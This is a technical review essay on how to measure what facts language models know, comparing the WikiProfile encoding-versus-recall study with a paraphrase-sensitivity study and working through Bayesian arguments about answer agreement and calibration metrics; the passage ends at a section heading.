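Qwen3-8B knew between 6% and 38% of SimpleQuestions facts, depending on the rule. Two studies from 2026 made similar counts for 13 models each, including some much stronger than Qwen3-8B, and their results seem to conflict. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that the best models store nearly every fact in the test, and found no significant effect of phrasing. Faghih and colleagues found that models often switch between right and wrong answers when the wording changes.

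### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion wanted to know why models give wrong answers. They call an error an encoding failure if the model never stored the fact, and a recall failure if the model stored it but doesn't produce it when asked.

Their test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten questions:

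- Two questions supply the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. In one the model continues the sentence, and in the other it answers a question placed after the text.
- Two direct questions ask for the bassist without the article's text, once in words close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday words.
- Two reverse questions name the bassist and ask for the band, again in two phrasings.
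- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with a list of options.

A model encodes a fact if more than half of its graded answers are right for at least one of the two questions that include the article's text, which is an any-wording rule. It knows the fact if more than half are right for each of the four open questions without the text, which is an all-wordings rule. These four questions are harder, and two of them ask in the reverse direction. The multiple-choice questions don't count towards either rule.

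Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question at a temperature of 1. They ran every model with and without "thinking", where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the resulting answers, about 4.5 million in total. They left partly correct answers and non-answers out of the score, so a question with three right answers, one wrong answer and four refusals scores 3/4. They measured encoding only without thinking, because a model that reasons its way to an answer may not have stored it.

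Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and filtered them using Google Search, dropping a fact if any of its questions had several possible answers. The researchers then checked 237 facts by hand, each with at least one question that four strong models had all failed, and deleted 43. They found three errors in another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, so a few of the remaining failures are probably due to errors in the test.

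### Nearly all facts encoded, fewer known

The last column in this table counts a fact if the model passed in either mode.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8% | 41.5% | 57.3% |
| Gemma3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
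| Gemma3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models encode 95–98% of the facts but fail to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Their introduction gives the range without thinking as 25–33%, but the detailed results fit 26–34%, since the share of facts encoded but not known without thinking was 25.8% for Gemini-3-Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 did worse, with 92.1% of facts encoded and 35.5% encoded but not known. The figures with thinking slightly understate the failures, because they leave out facts that models knew without thinking but lost with it.

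Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the rules themselves. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two questions for 99% of facts and all four questions for 66%. Those figures are close to GPT-5's, even though this hypothetical model is equally likely to pass a question with or without the article's text. Real results aren't independent, so the comparison only shows that a gap this large doesn't necessarily mean a lot of stored knowledge is out of reach.

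Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It answered all four correctly for about 65%, so it failed in both directions for only about 8%. With only the direct questions, GPT-5 would have passed on about 83% of its encoded facts instead of 65%.

Calderon and colleagues also argue that scaling up a model improves encoding more than recall. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the smallest version had encoded few facts, so there were few it could fail to recall. Among the facts each version had encoded, the share it knew without thinking rose with model size, from about 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%. By this measure scaling helped recall a great deal, though the largest version still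 failed at least one of the four questions on more than half of the facts it had encoded.

The comparison between rare and popular facts has a similar problem. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from articles in the bottom fifth by page views and 99.5% of those from the top fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that recall is now the main difficulty with rare facts. They may be right, but both encoding scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a gap between them, and a stricter encoding test might have found a larger one.

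### The reversal curse

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues named the "reversal curse", a failure of models trained on statements of the form "A is B". Such a model can often give B when asked about A, but can't give A when asked about B. In WikiProfile's opening example, a model knows that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet can't answer which famous band played its first gig there.

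Twelve of the 13 models in WikiProfile recalled fewer facts on reverse questions than on direct ones. When the models chose from a list of options instead, nine did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The researchers shuffled the options so that the right one appeared in each position twice in eight tries, so a model couldn't pass by always choosing the same letter. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

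The multiple-choice results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model has stored the fact in only one direction, from band to bassist. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson offers Love and Money as an option, so the model could answer it by checking which of the four bands had Paterson as its bassist. The results show that the model can use the fact when the answer is among the options, but they don't show that it has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

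Counting only encoded facts could favour direct questions, because the encoding questions have the same answer as the direct ones. But reverse questions were still harder when Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places.

### Recovering facts by thinking

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but didn't know, and no more than about 20% of the facts it hadn't encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

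Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so a correct one comes up more often by chance. Thinking might also let the model infer the answer from other facts, or help it find an answer it had stored.

They tested the first explanation by estimating how many questions each model would get right at least once in eight samples, and how many nearly every time. More variety should raise the first number but not the second. In the models trained to think, both rose, so variety can't be the whole explanation. In most of the Gemma3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, the first number rose and the second fell.

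They prefer the third explanation to the second because most of the gains were on encoded facts and the questions need no chain of reasoning. They accept that this doesn't rule out inference. A model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work it out. The facts that a model misses even when given the article's text are also likely to be its hardest, and any method would recover fewer of those.

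### Can a model store a fact and be unable to retrieve it?

A behavioural test like WikiProfile can't show directly whether a fact is stored in the model. Training a model on known material comes closer to showing this. The experiments in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) used computer-generated facts, so the experimenters controlled every form in which the facts appeared in training. They tested the model on 300 facts that had appeared only as statements, using two ways of asking that hadn't appeared in training for any fact.

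| How other facts appeared in training | Retrieved in list form | Retrieved from a statement ending in a colon |
|---|---|---|
| All as statements | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 5% as requests | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% as requests | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| 5% as reworded statements instead | 0.3% | 6.2% |

In every row, the 300 facts were written only as statements. The rows differed in whether the model had practised answering requests about other facts. After the statement-only training, the model would have counted as knowing none of the 300 facts under an all-wordings rule that included a list question, or under an any-wording rule limited to the list form. This is good evidence that a model can absorb a fact without being able to produce it on request, although practice with requests may also have changed how the model stored the 300 facts. The evidence comes from a small artificial world, so the percentages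 don't carry over to GPT-5.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* assumes that a model stores each fact once and can reach it in several ways. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), whose experiments included setting parts of Google's Gemma-2 to zero, presents evidence that a model partly relies on different parameters for the same fact when the task format changes. If so, a model might complete a Wikipedia sentence correctly but fail the matching question because the parameters it uses for questions never acquired the fact. Whether to call that a failure of encoding or of recall would then be largely a matter of definition.

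### Small changes in accuracy, many changed answers

Faghih and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, used random subsets of two factual tests, SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511), and two mathematics tests. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following tips such as reordering the clauses or making the tone more polite. The researchers dropped any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original or failed the checks on meaning. The models answered by greedy decoding.

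Four judge models then labelled each answer to a factual question, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least three judges agreed, including both OpenAI judges. This left 405 TruthfulQA questions for GPT-4.1, for example. Questions with hard-to-grade answers are therefore probably under-represented.

Average accuracy over the rewordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. But for up to 23% of questions, the most common label across the rewordings differed from the label for the original wording. On the two factual tests, this share was highest for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where the labels differed for about 89 of 385 questions. The model's accuracy was still 16.9% under both the original wording and the most common label.

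The all-wordings and any-wording counts differ much more than the averages do:

| Model | SimpleQA: all | SimpleQA: average | SimpleQA: any | TruthfulQA: all | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 22.5% | 48.9% | 68.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
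| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 7.1% | 14.8% | 29.8% | 51.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 1.6% | 4.0% | 8.7% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 1.0% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 13.1% | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 18.3% | 37.4% |

The choice of rule can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o scores more than 8 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini under the any-wording rule but slightly lower under the all-wordings rule. This is probably because GPT-4o did not attempt 56% of the original questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and under the all-wordings rule a single refusal means the fact is not counted as known.

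Thinking raised Qwen-3 32B's all-wordings score on TruthfulQA from 44.1% to 69.8%, but its score on SimpleQA fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. This is roughly consistent with thinking mostly recovering facts that a model has already stored, since the model knew few of SimpleQA's answers in any wording. However, Faghih and colleagues didn't measure whether the model had stored the facts, and the judges agreed on different sets of questions with and without thinking.

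### Why 104 tests found no effect of phrasing

Calderon and colleagues checked whether results differed between the phrasing close to Wikipedia's words and the conversational one. They ran 104 tests, covering 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of questions. They found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

Each of these tests compared the distribution of passes and failures under one phrasing with the distribution under the other. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 facts right under each phrasing. They could be the same 800 facts, or 100 facts could be right only under the first phrasing and another 100 only under the second, so that a fifth of all facts switch. Both cases give 800 passes and 200 failures under each phrasing, so comparing the distributions can't distinguish them. Changes that cancel out in this way also explain how Qwen-3 1.7B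 could change so many labels in the Maryland study while its score stayed the same.

The tests could also have missed a modest difference in the totals because they used a strict correction. With that correction, a single difference would have needed to reach nearly 5 points to be significant, by an ordinary calculation for two independent groups of 2,150 facts with accuracy around 80%. Faghih and colleagues mostly measured smaller shifts in average accuracy than that.

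The null result supports only the narrow claim that neither phrasing was much easier overall. Calderon and colleagues make a broader claim, that models are "insensitive to question rephrasing" in their setup. Supporting it would require a count of the facts that a model got right in one phrasing and wrong in the other, which they don't report. The difference between the two studies' results could still be real, since two phrasings give a model fewer chances to get a fact wrong than eight or so, and the majority of eight samples may be steadier than one greedy answer when two answers are nearly tied.

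### Mixed labels without knowledge

Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of sets of rewordings contained at least two different labels. Their factual tests used three labels (correct, incorrect and not attempted), so a set counts as mixed even if the model guesses wrongly once and declines to answer the rest. The figure may therefore overstate how often a model knows a fact in one wording but not in another.

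Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of about 1% on SimpleQA and mixed labels on 47.2% of its sets. It was right under at least one rewording for 2.4% of questions and under all of them for 0.3%, so it was right under only some rewordings for 2.1%. In the remaining mixed sets, 45% of the total, it switched between a wrong answer and no answer. On the same test, GPT-4.1 had mixed labels on 29.7% of sets and was right under only some rewordings for 24.2%, so most of its mixed sets included a right answer.

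Wording also affects how readily a model guesses. GPT-3.5 answered 36.5% of the original SimpleQA questions incorrectly and did not attempt 54.4%. On the rewordings, it averaged 27.8% incorrect and 65.1% not attempted. Its accuracy fell by only two percentage points, so rewording mainly made it decline to answer more often.

The labels can also hide disagreement. A model that names Rome, Naples and Milan as Dante's birthplace gets the label "incorrect" three times, so it looks perfectly consistent. Faghih and colleagues measured this only in mathematics, where they could treat each wrong number as a separate answer. For LLaMA-3 8B on the MATH-500 test, the most common label covered 91.7% of the wordings on average, but the most common number covered only 60.0%. They have no such figure for their factual questions, so their results don't give a score under the agreement rule.

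The 47% figure calls for some caution. GPT-4.1's any-wording and all-wordings scores on TruthfulQA differ by 27.2 points, so at least 27.2% of sets should contain two labels, but the main results report 21.0%. A more detailed breakdown in the appendix implies about 30% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA and about 61% for Qwen-3 1.7B on SimpleQA. The researchers don't explain the difference. The any-wording and all-wordings figures for the two factual tests don't have this problem. For GSM8K, one of the mathematics tests, however, the appendix gives GPT-4.1 an all-wordings score of 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another.

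### GPT-4.1 under each rule

GPT-4.1 took part in both studies, which makes it possible to set the counts side by side. These are its results without thinking:

| Rule | WikiProfile | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-wording | 95.6%, with the article's text supplied | 49.2% | 85.7% |
| Average | Not reported | 37.4% | 73.7% |
| All-wordings | 66.1%, including reverse questions | 25.0% | 58.5% |

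The share of facts that GPT-4.1 counts as knowing ranges from a quarter to nearly all, depending on the test and the rule. Comparisons along a row are risky because the tests contain different facts, and WikiProfile's encoding questions include a median of about 100 words of the source. The tests also treat refusals differently. Calderon and colleagues pass a wording with one right answer and seven refusals, while Faghih and colleagues don't count a refusal as correct.

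The average best predicts how often users will get a right answer, if their questions resemble the rewordings in the test. The all-wordings figure is more useful when people who ask the same thing in different words must all get the right answer, such as at a public advice service. WikiProfile's version would be too strict for a service that never receives reverse questions.

The encoding figure helps developers decide what to fix. If a model doesn't encode a fact, Calderon and colleagues suggest more training data or a larger model. If it encodes the fact but can't recall it, they suggest changes to later training, or thinking, which doesn't require teaching the model anything new. Profiling one frontier model this way costs about $500.

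The any-wording score shows how much models might gain from a better way of asking, if the right answers weren't luck. Faghih and colleagues argue that luck is very unlikely with open questions. To try to get this gain, they had models write their own rewordings of a SimpleQA question before answering it, and they report that this improved six of seven models. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far less often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 did better. Its right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers barely changed, but it still fell well short of its any-wording score of 49.2%.

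## Can agreement tell knowing from guessing?

A model that names Florence as Dante's birthplace under five wordings may have stored the fact, or it may have made the same guess five times. The agreement is stronger evidence of stored knowledge if a guessing model would rarely give the same answer to all five wordings. How often it would do so can range from almost never to always.

### The comparison in numbers

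Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the comparison exact. Let $K$ mean that the model has stored the fact, $G$ that it is guessing, and $A$ that its answers to all five wordings agree:

$$P(K\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid K)\,P(K)}{P(A\mid K)\,P(K)+P(A\mid G)\,P(G)}$$

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 facts, of which it knows 6,000 and guesses the other 4,000. A wording occasionally misleads the model, so its answers agree across rewordings for only 90% of the facts it knows, or 5,400.

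If guesses fall evenly and independently on ten answers, each of the last four guesses has a one-in-ten chance of matching the first. All five then agree on 0.01% of the 4,000 guessed facts, or less than one fact on average, so agreement makes it almost certain that the model knows the fact.

Agreement is weaker evidence if the model favours one guess. If it gives that guess 80% of the time, five guesses all match it in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of cases. About 1,311 guessed facts then show agreement alongside the 5,400 known ones, so the probability that the model knows a fact when its answers agree drops to about 80%.

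| Share of guesses that are the favourite | Five guesses agree | Probability of knowledge after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no favourite) | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 3% | 98% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 57% |

The last figure is below the tester's initial 60%, because the answers of a model that always guesses its favourite agree more often than those of a model that knows the fact but sometimes gets a wording wrong. With these numbers, agreement becomes evidence against knowledge once the favourite makes up about 98% of guesses.

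Agreement is stronger evidence of knowledge when the tester also checks the answers against a reference answer. In ParaRel, the most common answer for each relation was right for about 23% of facts. If a model's favourite guess is right that often, and matching answers about known facts are right, the model will give five matching right answers for only about 8% of the facts it guesses. The probability that it knows a fact after five matching right answers is then 95%, compared with 80% when the tester checks only whether the answers match.

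Disagreement is also evidence, and with the 80% favourite it lowers the probability that the model knows the fact from 60% to 18%. That drop depends heavily on the assumption that known facts nearly always give agreement. If they do so only 60% of the time, disagreement lowers the probability only to 47%.

### Five copies of the same newspaper

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, the story is probably true, because the agreement would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. If $H$ is the claim and $E_i$ is the $i$-th witness's report of it, the odds on the claim after $n$ reports are:

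$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(\neg H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(E_i\mid H)}{P(E_i\mid\neg H)}$$

If each report is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, five reports multiply the odds by 32, raising a probability of 50% to 97%.

The formula holds only if the witnesses are independent in the sense that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one report to help predict the next. Each report must also be evidence on its own. If a witness is just as likely to make the report when it is false as when it is true, the ratio is 1, and any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged.

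Philosophers have studied this question closely because of coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* distinguishes coherentism from the theory that fitting together makes beliefs true. Poston's *Coherence & Confirmation* (2021) describes "impossibility theorems" by Huemer, by Olsson, and by Bovens and Hartmann, which prove that under certain conditions coherence can't raise a claim's probability. Philosophers have taken the theorems to show that agreement adds support only if each report supports the claim by itself. That reading is open to dispute, since Poston's paper is about the theorems' limits.

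Rewordings put to one model don't meet the independence condition. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares a faulty kind of checking to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm what it reports. According to *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, the point is that justification has to appeal to something independent. In the formula, the first copy might double the odds, but each later copy multiplies them by 1, because the reader already knows what it contains. Five copies would raise a claim's probability from 50% to 67%, the same as one copy.

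A model's five answers all come from the same parameters and the same training text. If that text gave the wrong birthplace for Dante, rewording the question wouldn't reveal the error. The second answer therefore adds little to the first as evidence of where Dante was born.

Rewording a question gives further evidence about whether the model has stored the fact, because it can expose a guess that depended on the old wording. BERT's answer for Adriaan Pauw's birthplace, for example, changed from Amsterdam to Madagascar when the wording changed. Checking a newspaper against another copy of the same paper is less informative, since the copies are always identical.

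But a cue in the subject's name stays in every rewording. Suppose that for 30% of guessed facts, the name determines the guess whatever the wording. At least 30% of guesses will then agree, and if the other numbers stay the same, the probability that the model knows a fact when its answers agree can't exceed 82%, even with 500 wordings. If the model instead guesses independently for each wording, giving its most likely answer 80% of the time, ten wordings would raise that probability from 80% to 93%, provided that known facts still agreed 90% of the time.

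### Agreement about people who don't exist

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, a 2021 paper by Cao, Lin and colleagues, gave early evidence that favourite guesses matter in practice. In its tests, models often ranked answers in much the same way when the subject's name was missing. A model might complete "Adam Doe was born in" with London because London often follows "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.

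Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork*, built on this finding with a sorting method called PRISM. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, using ParaRel's wordings for seven relations. They count an answer as confident if it is among the model's three most probable answers for at least five wordings. Besides ordinary text that asks for no fact, PRISM has three groups:

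- Guesswork: the answer is of the right type but appears in the top three for only one wording, and the subject is little known. GPT-2 XL completed "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" with Russia, when the reference answer was Berlin.
- Heuristics recall: the answer is confident, but the subject is invented, and the researchers detected exactly one kind of cue that could explain it.
- Exact fact recall: the answer is confident and correct, the subject is real and fairly popular on Wikipedia, and the researchers detected no cue.

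Agreement separates guesswork from heuristics and recall, but it can't separate those two from each other, because both meet the same standard for agreement. When asked for the citizenship of two nonexistent people, GPT-2 XL had Ukraine among its top three answers for "Serok Nuvrome" in six wordings and Canada for "Balo Windhair" in five.

Better models were no less consistent about invented subjects. From GPT-2 XL to the larger Llama 2, the number of real facts that qualified as exact recall rose from 191 to 601, while the number of invented "facts" in the heuristics group rose slightly, from 1,868 to 2,062. A model can therefore meet this standard of agreement in many cases where there is no fact to know. The counts don't show how common such cases are in ordinary use, because Saynova and colleagues generated thousands of names and filtered the real facts strictly.

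The standard is lenient for some relations. An answer must appear for all five wordings for birthplace, but for only five of 16 for country of origin, and many of the 16 are nearly identical ("created in", "that was created in"). The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples and believe that slightly different values would not change the groups much.

They looked for three kinds of cue. The answer could overlap with the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL placed "Olre Hellspirit" in Hell. The name could suggest a country or city, which they checked by asking where the name is common. The rest of the sentence could suggest the answer without the name, which they checked by replacing the name with "He", "She" or "It".

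These checks missed some cases. The researchers found no cue for another 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects. Some of these answers are easy to explain, such as "philosophy" as the field of "Nina Schopenhauer". More than half were about invented capital cities, whose names may have hinted at a country.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that earlier research on the inner workings of GPT-2 XL had treated as known because the model answered correctly. A cue could explain 510 of the answers, and about 365 of the facts concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Only 478, or 40%, met the standard for exact recall. The number the model knew could be higher, because it can know a person's nationality even when the nationality could be guessed from the name. It could also be lower, because the set had only one wording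 per fact, so some of the 478 could be lucky guesses.

The groups also differed when the researchers blocked the connections in GPT-2 XL that carry information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence. The probability of the model's answer fell by as much as 80% for exact recall but hardly changed for heuristics. So the model seems to produce the two kinds of agreement in different ways. However, the exact-recall subjects were real and fairly popular, while the heuristics subjects were invented, so part of the difference may come from how familiar the names were.

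### Does seeing a statement in training produce agreement?

If agreement comes from what a model has stored, it should be higher for text that the model saw in training. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci tested this with sentences from medical abstracts in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025). Some sentences came from older abstracts in the Pile, a public collection of text that six of their seven models had trained on. The others came from abstracts published after 2024, which the models couldn't have seen.

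Each sentence came with five rewordings. The models had to decide whether each sentence described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. To measure agreement, the researchers correlated the probabilities that a model gave the four options under different wordings. For the six Pile-trained models, the average correlation was below 0.2, and agreement was no higher on sentences from the training text than on new ones. Accuracy was also about the same on both and no better than chance.

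The seventh model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, wasn't trained on the Pile, though it may have seen the abstracts elsewhere. Its correlation was above 0.7, but it classified only 32.8% of the sentences correctly. On a second measure, how far the probabilities themselves moved, Qwen was less stable than the models without instruction training. Those models gave all four options nearly equal probabilities, which left little room for movement.

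This is only weak evidence about factual recall. The models were given each sentence to classify, which is a different task from recalling its content. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reliable memorisation takes more than 100 repetitions, and most of these sentences probably appeared far less often. Their result shows that exposure to a statement doesn't automatically produce agreement, but it doesn't show how agreement behaves for facts that a model has learned well.

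They also found that models chose the same wrong option consistently for 60–75% of the questions, and suggested that those questions were ambiguous. A model that tended to pick one option whatever the question would produce much the same pattern. About 34% of the older sentences described a correlation, so a program that always answered "correlation" would be consistently wrong on the other 66%.

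### Right answers learned separately

A model can also give matching correct answers by drawing on separately stored copies of a fact. For example, it might learn where a company is headquartered once from English text and again from German text. To study this, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 simple factual questions in English, then asked them again using the model's own English rewordings and its own translations into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish.

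They argue that matching wrong answers are better evidence of a common source than matching right ones. A model could learn the truth separately in each language, but it is less likely to learn the same mistake twice. Their example is a model that gives Marrakesh instead of Rabat as the capital of Morocco in both English and German.

GPT-3.5's answers across languages and rewordings matched more often when its English answer was right than when it was wrong. Some of this gap is expected, because there are usually many more wrong answers than right ones, and uncertain guesses vary. To allow for that, Ohmer and colleagues also asked the same English question twice. The gap was smaller there than across languages and rewordings, so they concluded that the model had probably learned some of its right answers separately.

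They found more direct evidence in questions about writers' birth years and companies' headquarters. The model generally did better when a question was in the language of the country it was about, except on questions about Italian writers. For Dutch writers, its accuracy in Dutch was almost 4 percentage points above its average across languages.

Shared errors can come from a common guess rather than a stored fact. A model that guesses the capital city as the headquarters of every Italian company will answer "Rome" in all five languages, even for a company based elsewhere.

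Separate learning makes a model's answers more like independent witnesses, so their agreement is better evidence that the answer is true, but weaker evidence that the model has one fact it can express in any words. This could apply within English too, if a model learned "Dante was born in Florence" and "Dante's birthplace is Florence" from different texts.

### Thousands of possible answers, few plausible ones

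Faghih and colleagues use a different argument to rule out luck when they defend the any-wording score. They argue that open questions have so many possible answers that a correct guess is very unlikely. For example, a model asked for the capital of France could name any of thousands of cities.

This works if the guesses are spread evenly, but the probability $p$ that a guess is right matters more than the number of possible answers. With nine independent guesses, the chance of at least one right answer is $1-(1-p)^9$. The last column below again assumes that 60% of the facts are known, and that a known fact always gets at least one right answer.

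| Chance that one guess is right | At least one right in nine | Probability of knowledge after at least one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% | 71% |
| 1 in 4 | 92% | 62% |

In practice, a model that is guessing may choose among only a few answers. For the birthplace of the composer Conti, BERT gave about half of the probability to three cities, including about 17% to Florence, the reference answer. At that rate, nine independent guesses would include Florence 81% of the time, so at least one right answer in nine would raise the probability that the model knows the fact only from 60% to 65%.

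The question about France has a similar weakness. If "Paris" appears near "France" far more often than any other city does, a model doesn't have to choose among all the world's cities. On TruthfulQA, the choice may often be between repeating a popular misconception and denying it.

The Maryland results partly test whether the right answers were lucky guesses that varied with the wording. If they were, a question that a model got right at all would usually be right under only one or two of about nine wordings. GPT-4.1 answered 24.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly under some wordings but not all. Its average and all-wordings scores imply that it was right under about half of the wordings of these questions. That is too often for guesses that varied with the wording, and it supports Faghih and colleagues' view that the model knows many of these facts unreliably. It doesn't rule out that the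 model repeated the same guess under many wordings and the guess happened to be right.

### Controls that help

Agreement is stronger evidence of knowledge when the model rarely guesses the answer agreed on. For the model with an 80% favourite, agreement gave an 80% probability of knowledge, averaged over all answers. If the favourite is Rome and the right answers are spread evenly over ten cities, that probability is only 29% when all five answers are Rome, because most such cases are guesses. It rises to almost 100% when the five answers agree on any other city.

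An answer that is rare overall can still be an obvious guess for a particular subject. Seoul may be an uncommon birthplace in a test, but it is a likely guess for someone with a Korean name. So a tester has to consider how common the answer is among subjects with similar names.

Removing the subject from a prompt helps to reveal the model's favourite answer. If a model completes "He was born in ___" with Rome, then answering Rome for a named person is little evidence that it knows where that person was born. The tester should repeat this check for every wording, since the favourite can change with the sentence. To detect guesses based on cues in the name, the tester can ask about the name alone, as Saynova and colleagues did.

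This control also removes some real knowledge. PRISM flags an answer if it is among the model's ten most probable answers when the name is removed. That could exclude a person who was born in London, even if the model knows it. A flag therefore shows only that the model could have guessed the answer.

Invented subjects let a tester measure the number that the Bayesian comparison depends on most, which is how often guesses agree. The tester could make up 200 poets, ask for each one's birthplace in five wordings, and count how often all five answers match. With that share, $g$, the tester can also estimate the share of real facts that the model knows:

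$$P(K)=\frac{a-g}{k-g}$$

Here $a$ is the share of all real facts that show agreement, and $k$ is the same share among facts the model certainly knows. In the example with the 80% favourite, $a$ is 67%, $g$ is 33% and $k$ is 90%. These values give the 60% that the calculation started from.

Both $k$ and $g$ are hard to measure accurately. The facts that a model certainly knows are likely to be famous, and its answers about famous facts may change less under rewording than its answers about other facts. The invented names also need to resemble real ones, because a fantasy name may give the model fewer cues to guess from. A model that can decline to answer might do so for a name it has never seen but still guess about a real, obscure person, so invented names would understate how often its guesses agree.

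## How closely does agreement follow accuracy and confidence?

People who use a model to look up a fact usually have no reference answer and can't first test the model with questions about invented poets. But they can ask the question several times and see whether the answer changes. Many automated systems do this and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. When the aim is to predict correctness rather than detect knowledge, a lucky guess counts as a success, and a false answer that the model has stored counts as a failure.

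### Scoring agreement on ten questions

Suppose a tester samples 20 answers to each of ten questions. For each question, the tester records the share of answers that match the most common one, then checks the most common answer against the reference answer.

| Agreement | 100% | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

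AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher agreement in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.72, whereas random scores would give about 0.5.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the agreement scores with their ranks and correlates these with correctness. Here it is 0.38. The scale runs from −1 to 1, but a score can't reach 1 when the outcome is only right or wrong. If a share $p$ of the answers is right and there are no ties, then over many questions:

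$$\rho \approx (2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

When half the answers are right, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of only about 0.87, so a correlation of 0.4 is stronger than it would be if the maximum were 1.

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration is about the numbers themselves: of the answers with 90% agreement, about 90% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the questions into groups by agreement and averages the gap between agreement and accuracy, where $n_b$ of the $N$ questions are in group $b$:

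$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{agreement}_b\right|$$

In the example, the five questions with at least 80% agreement average 90% agreement, but only 60% of their answers are right. The other five average 50% agreement, and 40% of their answers are right. The gaps are 30 and 10 points. Because the two groups are the same size, the ECE is the simple average of the gaps, 20 points, or 0.20.

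Lowering every agreement score by 20 points would halve the calibration error but leave the AUROC at 0.72. A score of 50% for every question would be perfectly calibrated here but useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### Three sources of confidence

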